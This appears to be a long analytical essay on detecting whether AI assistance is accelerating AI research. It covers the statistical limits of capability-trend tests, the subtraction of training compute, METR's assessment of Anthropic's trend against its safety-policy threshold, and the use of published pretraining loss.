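
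Whether capability appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year on the ECI, the conversion by Ho and colleagues implies that the time horizon grows 7.6-fold each year. The ECI then shows no acceleration, but the gain measured in hours is 7.6 times as large in the second year as in the first. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon removes this acceleration, but not every distortion. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a steady pace would seem to speed up in the first range and slow down afterwards.

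The ECI may have similar stretches, and the residual test is particularly sensitive to them. The Llama models used to estimate k score between about 96 and 129, whereas the models under test score 150 or more. If points above 150 were easier to gain, so that the same improvement added 25% more of them, the illustrative developer's growth would rise from 13.1 to 16.4 points a year once its models passed 150. The analyst would still subtract 6.4 for compute, so the residual would rise by about half, from 6.7 to 10.0, even though the research had not changed.

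Algorithmic efficiency does not depend on the capability scale. It compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same capability, and two models that are equal on one scale are equal on any other that ranks models the same way. In the formula exp(Δb/k), stretching the scale by 25% multiplies both Δb and k by 1.25, so the factor cancels. This helps only if k is measured on models that score about as high as the ones under test. That would require a recent family of models trained with one recipe at several sizes and with known compute, which the leading developers have not published. Using pretraining loss avoids the benchmarks but leaves open how much a given fall in loss is worth.

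Comparisons between developers also remain valid if points above 150 are easier to gain, because every company whose models pass through that range should then seem to accelerate there. If one developer's scores start rising faster at 155 points and its competitors' scores did not, the scale alone cannot explain the difference. The developer may still have trained its models harder for the tests or used more compute on each answer.

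## The smallest misstatement the test can detect

A change in the residual is evidence about a developer's claim only if errors in the data would rarely produce a change that large. The errors that matter are in the growth rate since the claimed speedup, in compute's contribution to that growth, and in the earlier rate used as a baseline.

### The detection limit

An analyst usually finds a growth rate by fitting a straight line to a developer's scores over time. If the scores typically miss the line by σ points, the standard error of the growth rate is

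SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is each model's release date in years and t̄ is the average release date. About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth. More models reduce the error, but a longer period reduces it faster, because the formula squares each model's distance from the average date.

Suppose the illustrative developer releases six models at equal intervals over one year. Their release dates fall 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 years on either side of the midpoint, and the squares of these six distances add up to 0.70. With score noise of 1.5 points, about what the published range for GPT-5.5 implies, the growth rate has a standard error of 1.5 / √0.70, or 1.8 points a year.

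Suppose also that the analyst's estimate of the year's growth in training compute has a standard error of a factor of two. If k is 4 points, this adds an error of 4 × ln 2, or 2.8 points. The baseline's error is about 1.5 points if the analyst has two earlier years of data, with six models a year, and knows the total compute growth over those two years to within the same factor of two.

Independent errors partly offset one another, so the total is less than their sum:

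√(1.8² + 2.8² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.6 points a year

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would usually tell apart from noise. By convention, the test may give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it must detect a real change of this size 80% of the time. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and that the true change must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is the multiplier in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*.

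For the illustrative developer, the smallest detectable increase is 2.8 × 3.6, or about 10 points a year. The residual would have to grow about 2.5-fold, from 6.7 to nearly 17 points a year, before an outsider could expect to notice.

A smaller rise can still produce a significant estimate, since the estimate only has to exceed 7.1 points. But if the true rise is 2 points, as Anthropic's figures imply, any significant positive estimate will be at least 3.5 times the true rise. An analyst who publishes only significant results would therefore report large speedups even when the real ones are small.

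The 10-point limit is optimistic in some respects. Jakiela's *Power Calculations* uses t-values in the formula, and these are larger when there are few observations. If the analyst must estimate the score noise from the same six models, the multiplier for that part of the error is 3.7 instead of 2.8. Models released close together also tend to share errors. If the six releases were three pairs, each with a shared error, the score error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.8.

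Compute errors may not be independent either, because the model that separates the two periods affects both residuals. If all the compute uncertainty comes from that model, the total error is 4.6 points and the detection limit is about 13 points.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the date of the speedup before looking at the scores. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a break more likely to appear by chance. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, the most likely break in the trend on two of the measures fell on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. One break was clear. For the other, the F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, was 7.2. That would be significant for any series of eight or more models if the date had been chosen in advance. After allowing for the search over dates, the researchers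 found that a break this strong would appear by chance 12% of the time.

### What better data would change

The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time:

| Data available | Total error, points a year | Detectable change, points a year | Necessary growth of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.6 | 10.2 | 2.5× |
| Exact compute for the later year | 2.3 | 6.5 | 2.0× |
| Exact compute for both periods | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.8× |
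| Two later years instead of one | 2.2 | 6.0 | 1.9× |
| Two later years and exact compute throughout | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.4× |
| Score noise of 3 points in the later year | 4.8 | 13.4 | 3.0× |
| Only one year of baseline data | 4.7 | 13.1 | 3.0× |

Exact compute figures for both periods would nearly halve the limit, and a developer could publish them immediately. A longer period would lower the limit about as much, because it makes the fitted line more precise and spreads the compute error over more time. But the benefit depends on the speedup lasting. In the earlier example of a one-time doubling of research output, the residual was 46% above normal in the first year but averaged only 28% above normal over two years. The second year of data would therefore reduce the average effect almost as much as it reduces the limit.

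More data from the later period also cannot make up for a poor baseline. With a baseline error of 1.5 points, the limit never falls below 4.2 points a year, however many models the developer later releases. Even the best case in the table has a limit of 2.7 points, more than the 2-point rise.

Judgement calls in the analysis add error that the formula leaves out. METR had access to internal benchmark scores and compute records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its 95% interval for the slope ratio was still 1.5 to 2.8, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and an outsider has to make the same choices with less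 data.

### When an error in the compute slope cancels

The starting case treats k as exact, although the three Llama families gave values from 2.9 to 4.8 ECI points. Whether this matters depends on what happened to compute growth. If total capability growth is g₁ in the first period and g₂ in the second, and compute grows by factors of G₁ and G₂ a year, then

rise in the residual = (g₂ − g₁) − k(ln G₂ − ln G₁)

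If compute grew at the same rate in both periods, the last term is zero and k drops out, so the analyst can use a badly wrong k and still get the right rise in points. If compute growth changed, part of the error remains. Suppose the true k is 2.9 and the analyst uses 4. If compute growth goes from fivefold to tenfold a year, the analyst understates the rise by 0.8 points. If compute instead stops growing, the analyst overstates the rise by 1.8 points.

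The error also remains if k changes between the periods, for example because the developer adopts a method that works better at larger scale.

Even when k cancels from the observed rise, it still affects the predicted one. A progress multiplier of 2 doubles the earlier residual, so the predicted rise is 8.5 points a year with the lowest k and 5.4 with the highest. An analyst who observes a rise of 7 points could therefore conclude that the developer had overstated or understated its speedup, depending on which Llama family supplied the k.

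### Real and simulated accelerations

The 2024 acceleration offers a check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the index. Growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, implying standard errors of about 1.5 each. The smallest detectable difference is therefore about 6 points, and the observed difference was 7.1.

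A near-doubling of the whole industry's growth, with about two years of data on either side, was only slightly above the detection limit, even before subtracting the contribution of compute. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line.

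Ho and colleagues got a much more optimistic result from simulated data. They generated models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and faster afterwards, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0 or 100%. They then estimated capability from the remaining scores, fitted two lines to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

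At a moderate noise level, this method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if every model accelerated. Accelerations of 4× and 8× took nearly as long to detect. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so a speedup confined to one company would take longer to detect.

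This speed came with the high rate of false alarms mentioned earlier, which averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If half of all developers had accelerated and the method caught 80% of them, about a third of its alarms would still be false, compared with about one in 17 at the conventional false-alarm rate of 5%. The method would also have missed the 2024 acceleration, whose slope ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

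The simulations and the detection limit measure different things. The simulations measure how soon an alarm goes off when total capability growth doubles, which would add 13.1 points a year for the illustrative developer. Doubling the residual would add only 6.7. The example in the paper also has about 60 models a year instead of six, with noise of only about 1.2 points. If all 15 models from three months count, the standard error formula gives a limit of about 11 points a year, so by this formula too, a 13-point rise could be detectable within three months.

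The residual test is so much slower because compute growth is uncertain. Over three months, a twofold uncertainty about compute growth is equivalent to an error of 11 points a year, which raises the limit to more than 30. An analyst can therefore use the slope ratio as an early warning, but needs at least a year of data, and preferably better compute figures, to test a developer's claim about its research.

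### Overstated and understated speedups

To show that a developer has overstated its speedup, an analyst must reject the hypothesis that the residual rose by at least as much as the claim implies. To show an understatement, the analyst must reject the hypothesis that it rose by no more than the claim implies. Failing to reject a claim does not confirm it, because noisy data may be compatible with the claimed speedup, a much larger one, and none at all.

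Suppose a developer claims a progress multiplier of 4 when the true multiplier is 1.2. The claim implies a residual of 26.8 points a year, but the real one is 8.0, a gap of 18.8 points. The limit of 10 points applies to a comparison with no change, not to this one. To test a fourfold claim, the analyst multiplies the baseline by 4, which also multiplies its error, from 1.5 to 6 points. The total error is then 6.9 points, and the analyst would catch the overstatement about 78% of the time. Halving the baseline's error would raise this to 99%.

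The result is very different if "4×" means uplift, as it did in Anthropic's staff survey. With an elasticity of 0.55, the survey figure predicts a rise 5.9 points larger than Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 does in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With the elasticity that Anthropic's own figures imply, the gap is 1.4 points. Both gaps are well below the limit, so the test could miss an error of more than a factor of two in a productivity claim.

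The test is unlikely to expose a small claim, even one that is entirely false. If a developer claims a multiplier of 1.3 but has had no speedup, the predicted rise of 2 points will not occur. The test would detect this only about 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. Detecting a 2-point gap reliably would require reducing the total error to about 0.7 points, a fifth of its present size. If the analyst could do this only by adding more data of the same kind, they would need roughly 25 times as much.

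In the understatement case, a developer denies any speedup when the true multiplier is 2. The residual rises by 6.7 points, which the two-sided test detects only about 45% of the time. A one-sided test, which checks only for a rise, increases the chance of detection to 58%. With exact compute figures for the later year, even the two-sided test would detect the rise about 82% of the time.

The test is also more likely to catch a developer that is hiding a doubling of overall progress, the measure used in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that for overall progress to double, the algorithmic part would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For the illustrative developer, that is a rise of about 10 to 13 points a year, which the test would detect roughly 80 to 95% of the time.

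Real disagreements can be much narrower than this. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 but the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

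An outside test of capability scores could not settle that disagreement. For the illustrative developer, overall progress at 2 times the old rate rather than 1.8 times adds 2.6 points a year, about a quarter of the detection limit. METR could raise the question only because it had read the private report.

### Why a missing rise is stronger evidence

If a claimed large speedup is real, the residual should rise visibly, because few things are likely to lower it enough to cancel that rise. But the residual could also rise visibly without the speedup, because many things other than AI can raise it.

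The blogger nostalgebraist gives a real example of the problem in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and many people attributed this to AI assistance. nostalgebraist asks why the cause could not be the same change in training methods, reaching Anthropic later. The size of the rise fits either explanation.

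A rough calculation illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose a developer claims a multiplier of 2, and the only alternative is that AI had no effect. If nothing else could change the residual, the predicted rise of 6.7 points would favour the claim by about 4.5 to 1, and no rise would count against it by about 4 to 1. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that something other than AI added 6.7 points during the same period. The same observed rise would then favour the claim by less than 2 to 1, but no rise would still count against it by about 4 to 1.

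For a claimed multiplier of 4, the absence of a rise would count against the claim by more than 100 to 1 if the errors follow a bell curve. How strongly a rise would support the claim depends on how large the effects of other causes can be. The 2024 acceleration suggests they can be large, since it raised the industry's residual about fivefold with the average k.

Finding no rise is strong evidence against a claimed speedup only if the newest models contain the research that AI supposedly accelerated. An overestimate of compute growth could also hide a real rise. If the test assumed fivefold growth for a developer whose compute did not grow, the error would hide 6.4 points a year. That is nearly the whole effect of a multiplier of 2, but less than a third of the 20-point rise that a multiplier of 4 implies.

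## Anthropic's capability trend in 2026

The fullest attempt so far to judge an AI speedup from a capability trend concerns Anthropic. Its safety policy requires it to ask whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, which would mean roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic explains in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a doubling caused by more staff or compute would not count, because the company wants to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development.

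Cotra summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July as having two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The second is that research automation plausibly caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A capability trend bears directly on the first condition. Anthropic uses it mainly to rule out a crossing, on the grounds that if capabilities have not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated them. This reasoning has a gap, because slower compute growth can hide faster research. If the illustrative developer's residual doubled while its training compute stopped growing, its models would improve by 13.4 points a year instead of 13.1, and the trend would barely change.

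Earlier system cards used a set of automated research tasks for the same purpose. Mythos Preview passed almost all the human-level thresholds on those tasks, so the tasks could no longer rule anything out.

### The April jump

Anthropic calculates its own index, the AECI, with the same kind of statistical fit that Epoch AI uses. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of scores, so AECI points are not directly comparable with public ones. Anthropic uses each Claude model's highest-scoring setting and leaves out models that did not set a new company record. It then calculates the slope ratio at a chosen breakpoint.

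For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second result depends on a gain made in two months, and over such a short period a 3-point error in either model's score changes the slope by 18 points a year. An error of that size is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

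Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward, but gave four reasons for not crediting AI with a doubling:

- Staff who worked on the advances behind the jump said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- Mythos Preview's score reflects research that people did with earlier models, so it cannot show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research.
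- The fourfold uplift in the staff survey implied a progress multiplier below 2.
- Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself shrank when Anthropic looked into them. In some cases, the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Only the first of these directly addresses what caused the bend. Anthropic calls it its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would help competitors. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. The claim is plausible, given how much weaker the earlier models were, but outsiders cannot verify it.

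Anthropic based its decision mostly on its own experience, more than on the trend. In that experience, Mythos Preview was nowhere near able to replace its senior researchers, but the company held this conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model.

### Opus 4.7 and the corrected scale

Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, a lead of about five months at that pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line.

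The slope of 13.6 is lower than the 15.7 in the April chart, although both lines end at Opus 4.6. Part of the reason may be a mistake that *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found in the first version of the scale. Anthropic had assigned 130 points to an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from later in 2024 instead of to the original. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the 20 points between the two models covered a smaller real improvement than intended, which made every slope too steep. The error would not change the slope ratios, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

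Opus 4.7's small gain suggests that the jump in Mythos came from scale. Mythos models belong to a tier above Opus, which was previously Anthropic's top tier. A better training method should help models of every size, whereas a larger training run helps only the model that receives it. However, Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in training to use any new methods, or the methods may work better in larger models.

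### From one jump to a faster trend

In September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 161.98, with an interval of 158.20 to 169.00, and interpreted the jump as a single upward shift in the trend. The interval is 10.8 points wide, more than nine months of progress at the old pace. It extends almost twice as far above the score as below it, presumably because few benchmarks were hard enough to show whether the model was even better.

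Anthropic's statements about its research speedup meanwhile moved closer to the threshold. Its August risk report still put the speedup below 2, and according to Brinsa, the company thought its private estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and one of about 1.7 from the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku tier. Anthropic then warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

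METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, took no payment for the work. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny.

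METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had since March 2024. Its fitted line rises about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. The increase of roughly 14 points a year is larger than the 10-point detection limit for the illustrative developer. METR's ratio of 1.9 is also close to the lowest ratio Anthropic calculated in April, 1.86. Anthropic wrote then that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, and METR's evidence suggests that it did for at least another six months.

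The main evidence against a single jump comes from models in METR's data that Anthropic had not released. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit this pattern, but the unreleased ones kept improving too quickly to fit it.

A rough calculation also suggests that the jump was too small to produce METR's slope by itself. If models are evenly spaced over a year, a jump halfway through adds 1.5 times its height to the slope of a line fitted to that year. A jump of 5.8 points would therefore add 8.7 points a year, leaving about 5 of the extra 14 unexplained. Explaining all 14 would take a jump of about 9 points. Mythos Preview's score is uncertain enough to allow a jump that large, but the later models are evidence against it.

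The data may contain both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the slope changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to allow time for it to affect later models. dprkay tentatively concluded that progress had recently reached about twice the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

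The trend also differs between the two tiers. dprkay found that Anthropic's models other than Mythos had been improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year for Mythos. The tiers were 4.8 points apart in April, so at these rates the Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models within seven to ten months. That is unlikely, so at least one rate will probably have to change. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have distilled its Opus models from Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly. If so, part of the Opus models' improvement comes from compute that Anthropic used for Mythos.

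Benchmark choice is another source of doubt. Todd reported in the spring that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the public index's existing trend. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

### A late arrival of the 2024 acceleration

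nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both this acceleration and the one in 2024, and simply reached Anthropic later. When the companies are considered separately, the 2024 acceleration of the frontier turns out to have been an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held the lead for a while. Each company's trend was close to a straight line before and after its break, and each sped up once, by about the same factor. The frontier is therefore not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024.

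The break in Anthropic's trend also appears in the public index, so private benchmarks cannot fully explain it. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's best score rose from 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. That is roughly 20 points a year, with a margin of error of about 10.

One difficulty for nostalgebraist's proposal is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's capability trend changed. The proposal could still be right if Anthropic only later did this kind of training on a large scale. METR agrees with nostalgebraist that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then.

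OpenAI's record could help distinguish between the two explanations. If AI assistance were the main cause, a company that uses agents as heavily as OpenAI should eventually show a second acceleration. OpenAI's standard models showed no sign of one by April 2026, having gained 12.2 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This supports nostalgebraist only weakly, because OpenAI's agents did not work more hours than its human researchers until June.

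Hiring is another possible explanation. dprkay notes that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities at Anthropic grows 1.5x to 2x a year. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### Subtracting compute from the jump

All of the slopes so far include the effect of larger training runs, which could account for nearly all of Mythos Preview's jump. The model cost about five times as much as Opus, and some observers inferred that it was about five times as large.

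Suppose that Anthropic also used five times as much training compute as for Opus 4.6. With a k of 4 points, the extra compute would add 4 × ln 5, or 6.4 points. The old trend already includes normal compute growth, which would have added about 1.1 points in the two months between the models. The remaining 5.3 points would explain nearly all of the 5.8-point excess. The lowest and highest values of k from the Llama families give a range of 3.8 to 6.4 points.

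This comparison mixes two scales, because k is in public ECI points and the excess is in AECI points. The public scores of Anthropic's best models rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, compared with 13.6 on the corrected AECI. If both figures cover roughly the same models, an AECI point is worth about 1.1 public points, and the compute part falls from 5.3 to 4.9 AECI points. But the two indices use largely different benchmarks, so a single conversion factor may not hold near the top of the scale.

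The price is much weaker evidence of the model's size than the arithmetic makes it seem. It includes Anthropic's profit margin, and the company had little reason to price the model for a mass market because it offered it only to selected partners. Training compute also depends on the amount of training text and on reinforcement learning, so even an accurate estimate of size would not determine it. If the model were twice as large and trained on the same amount of text, compute would explain less than 2 points of the excess. If it were five times as large and Anthropic increased the text in proportion, training compute would rise 25-fold, which would add about 12 points, twice the excess.

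Another approach is to estimate training compute directly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos Preview, which is roughly on the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic's earlier models may have been below that trend, so Mythos Preview could still be a large increase in compute for Anthropic.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this could mean METR has ruled out compute only as an explanation for the steeper slope since October 2025, or that it has also ruled out an unusually large training run for Mythos Preview.

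If Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's compute trend, dprkay argues, then Opus 4.7 and its successor Opus 4.8 were probably well below it. In that case, there could be an improvement in methods that the Opus 4.7 score doesn't show, because a model that reaches the old capability trend with half the usual compute has a residual 2.8 points higher than the trend implies. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the relative training compute of the three models, even without absolute figures.

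Benchmark scores also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Subtracting compute from METR's trend

Compute is a much less plausible explanation for METR's slope than for the jump. The table treats AECI points as equal to public ones, uses a k of 4 points, and assumes that Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year before October 2025. Total growth is 15.3 points a year before that date and 29 after it. Under these assumptions, training compute explains 6.4 of the earlier 15.3 points, which leaves a residual of 8.9.

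| Growth in training compute since October 2025 | Part due to compute, points a year | Residual, points a year | Residual relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 6.4 | 22.6 | 2.5× |
| Tenfold | 9.2 | 19.8 | 2.2× |
| 25-fold | 12.9 | 16.1 | 1.8× |
| About 150-fold | 20.1 | 8.9 | 1.0× |

The third row corresponds to a normal year of compute growth plus a one-off fivefold increase for Mythos Preview. Even then, the residual rises by about 80%. Compute would have to grow about 150-fold in a year to explain the whole acceleration, or nearly 90-fold with the highest k. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing only about fourfold a year.

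The result in the first row varies little with k. The residual is 2.3 times its old value with the lowest k and 2.8 times with the highest. METR's slope ratio is a larger source of uncertainty. If compute growth was steady, the residual is 1.9 times its old value at the lower end of the ratio's interval (1.5) and four times at the upper end (2.8).

Subtracting the gains that training compute explains therefore weakens the case that Mythos Preview alone showed a research speedup, but strengthens the case that Anthropic's methods and data have since been improving much faster. It does not show that AI caused the improvement.

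### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but describes this judgement as substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid disclosing information that could help other developers.

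If the 80% is right, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how one reads the threshold. AI added about 11 of the extra 13.7 points a year, and without AI the trend would have risen by about 18 points a year. AI therefore made overall progress 1.6 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. On Cotra's reading of the July policy, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because progress is running at about twice its old rate and AI plausibly explains most of the increase. METR also thought an earlier crossing was plausible, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low.

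The same figures cast doubt on Anthropic's April estimate of how much productivity affects progress. If compute growth held steady, the residual would be about 11.6 points a year without AI and 22.6 with it, a progress multiplier of about 1.9. The April system card implied an elasticity of 0.19, at which that multiplier requires an uplift of about 30-fold. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now estimate their uplift at about 12-fold, and it was lower during most of the research behind the models METR measured.

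An uplift of 12 would require an elasticity of about 0.27, and an uplift of 4 would require 0.48, which is close to the 0.5 that Cotra assumes. If staff overestimate their own uplift, as programmers did in METR's earlier trial, the elasticity must be even higher. Either Anthropic's April calculation understated the effect of productivity on progress, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR believes.

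## What published pretraining loss adds

Much of the uncertainty about Anthropic's capability trend comes from the benchmarks used to estimate it. Pretraining loss can be measured without those benchmarks, because it depends only on how well a base model (one with no training after pretraining) predicts unseen text. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of their own loss figures.

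*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40%.

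### Reading a residual from loss

When a developer trains models of different sizes with the same recipe, their loss falls along a predictable curve called a scaling law:

L = E + a·F^(−p)

L is the loss and F is training compute. E is the floor, the part of the loss that remains because the text itself is unpredictable. The exponent p describes how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows, and a depends on methods and data, so better research lowers a. Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

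−ln(L − E) = p ln F − ln a

This has the same form as C = k ln F + b. The exponent p takes the place of the compute slope, and the residual is the fall in ln a.

For example, suppose E is 0.5 and p is 0.1, and a developer's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.86 while its training compute doubles. The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.40 to 0.36. With the old methods, that drop would have taken (0.40/0.36)^(1/0.1), or about 2.9 times the compute. The developer's compute only doubled, so its algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.4.

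The result depends heavily on the floor, E. If E is 0.3 instead, the same fall in loss requires 2.0 times the compute, and the residual is zero. To estimate E and p, an analyst needs losses from several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Developers often have this data because they test new methods on small models before a large training run.

One advantage of loss over a benchmark index is that it can be measured more precisely, because a text of a million tokens provides a million measurements. If the loss on individual tokens typically differs from the average by 2 units, the standard error of the average is 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002. In the example, that is equivalent to an error of 5% in compute, whereas an error of 1.5 ECI points is equivalent to about 45%. The real error in loss is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but much of it cancels in comparisons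 because every model is tested on the same text.

Loss also has no perfect score that strong models soon reach, although equal improvements in method lower it less as it approaches its floor. It also leaves out most of the effect of inference compute. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI found that reasoning at length before answering does not lower a model's perplexity. An analyst who uses loss therefore does not have to work out how long each model was allowed to reason.

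Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives a real example of the method. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, measured loss on private code its models had not seen. One of its models matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 0.202 bits per byte. DeepSeek's model took 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 61 times the 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP that Magic's took. Magic estimates the ratio at 48, based on a curve fitted to several of its models.

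The measured advantage depends on the text used to calculate loss. Compared with the same DeepSeek model, Magic's advantage was 21× on mathematics papers, 120× on computer science papers and 127× on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The logarithm of the largest figure is 1.6 times that of the smallest. A developer that trains on more text similar to the test text will appear to have better methods in general. For this reason, Patel and Han avoided using loss in their experiment.

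Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the losses on all the tokens in a text add up to 900, the average is 0.90 when the tokenizer makes 1,000 tokens and 0.75 when it makes 1,200, even though the model predicts the text equally well in both cases. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their losses per token would look too low in a direct comparison. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, as Magic does, solves this problem.

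### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure in safety standards and in slowing down development. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same hidden text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that produced OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics about 0.76.

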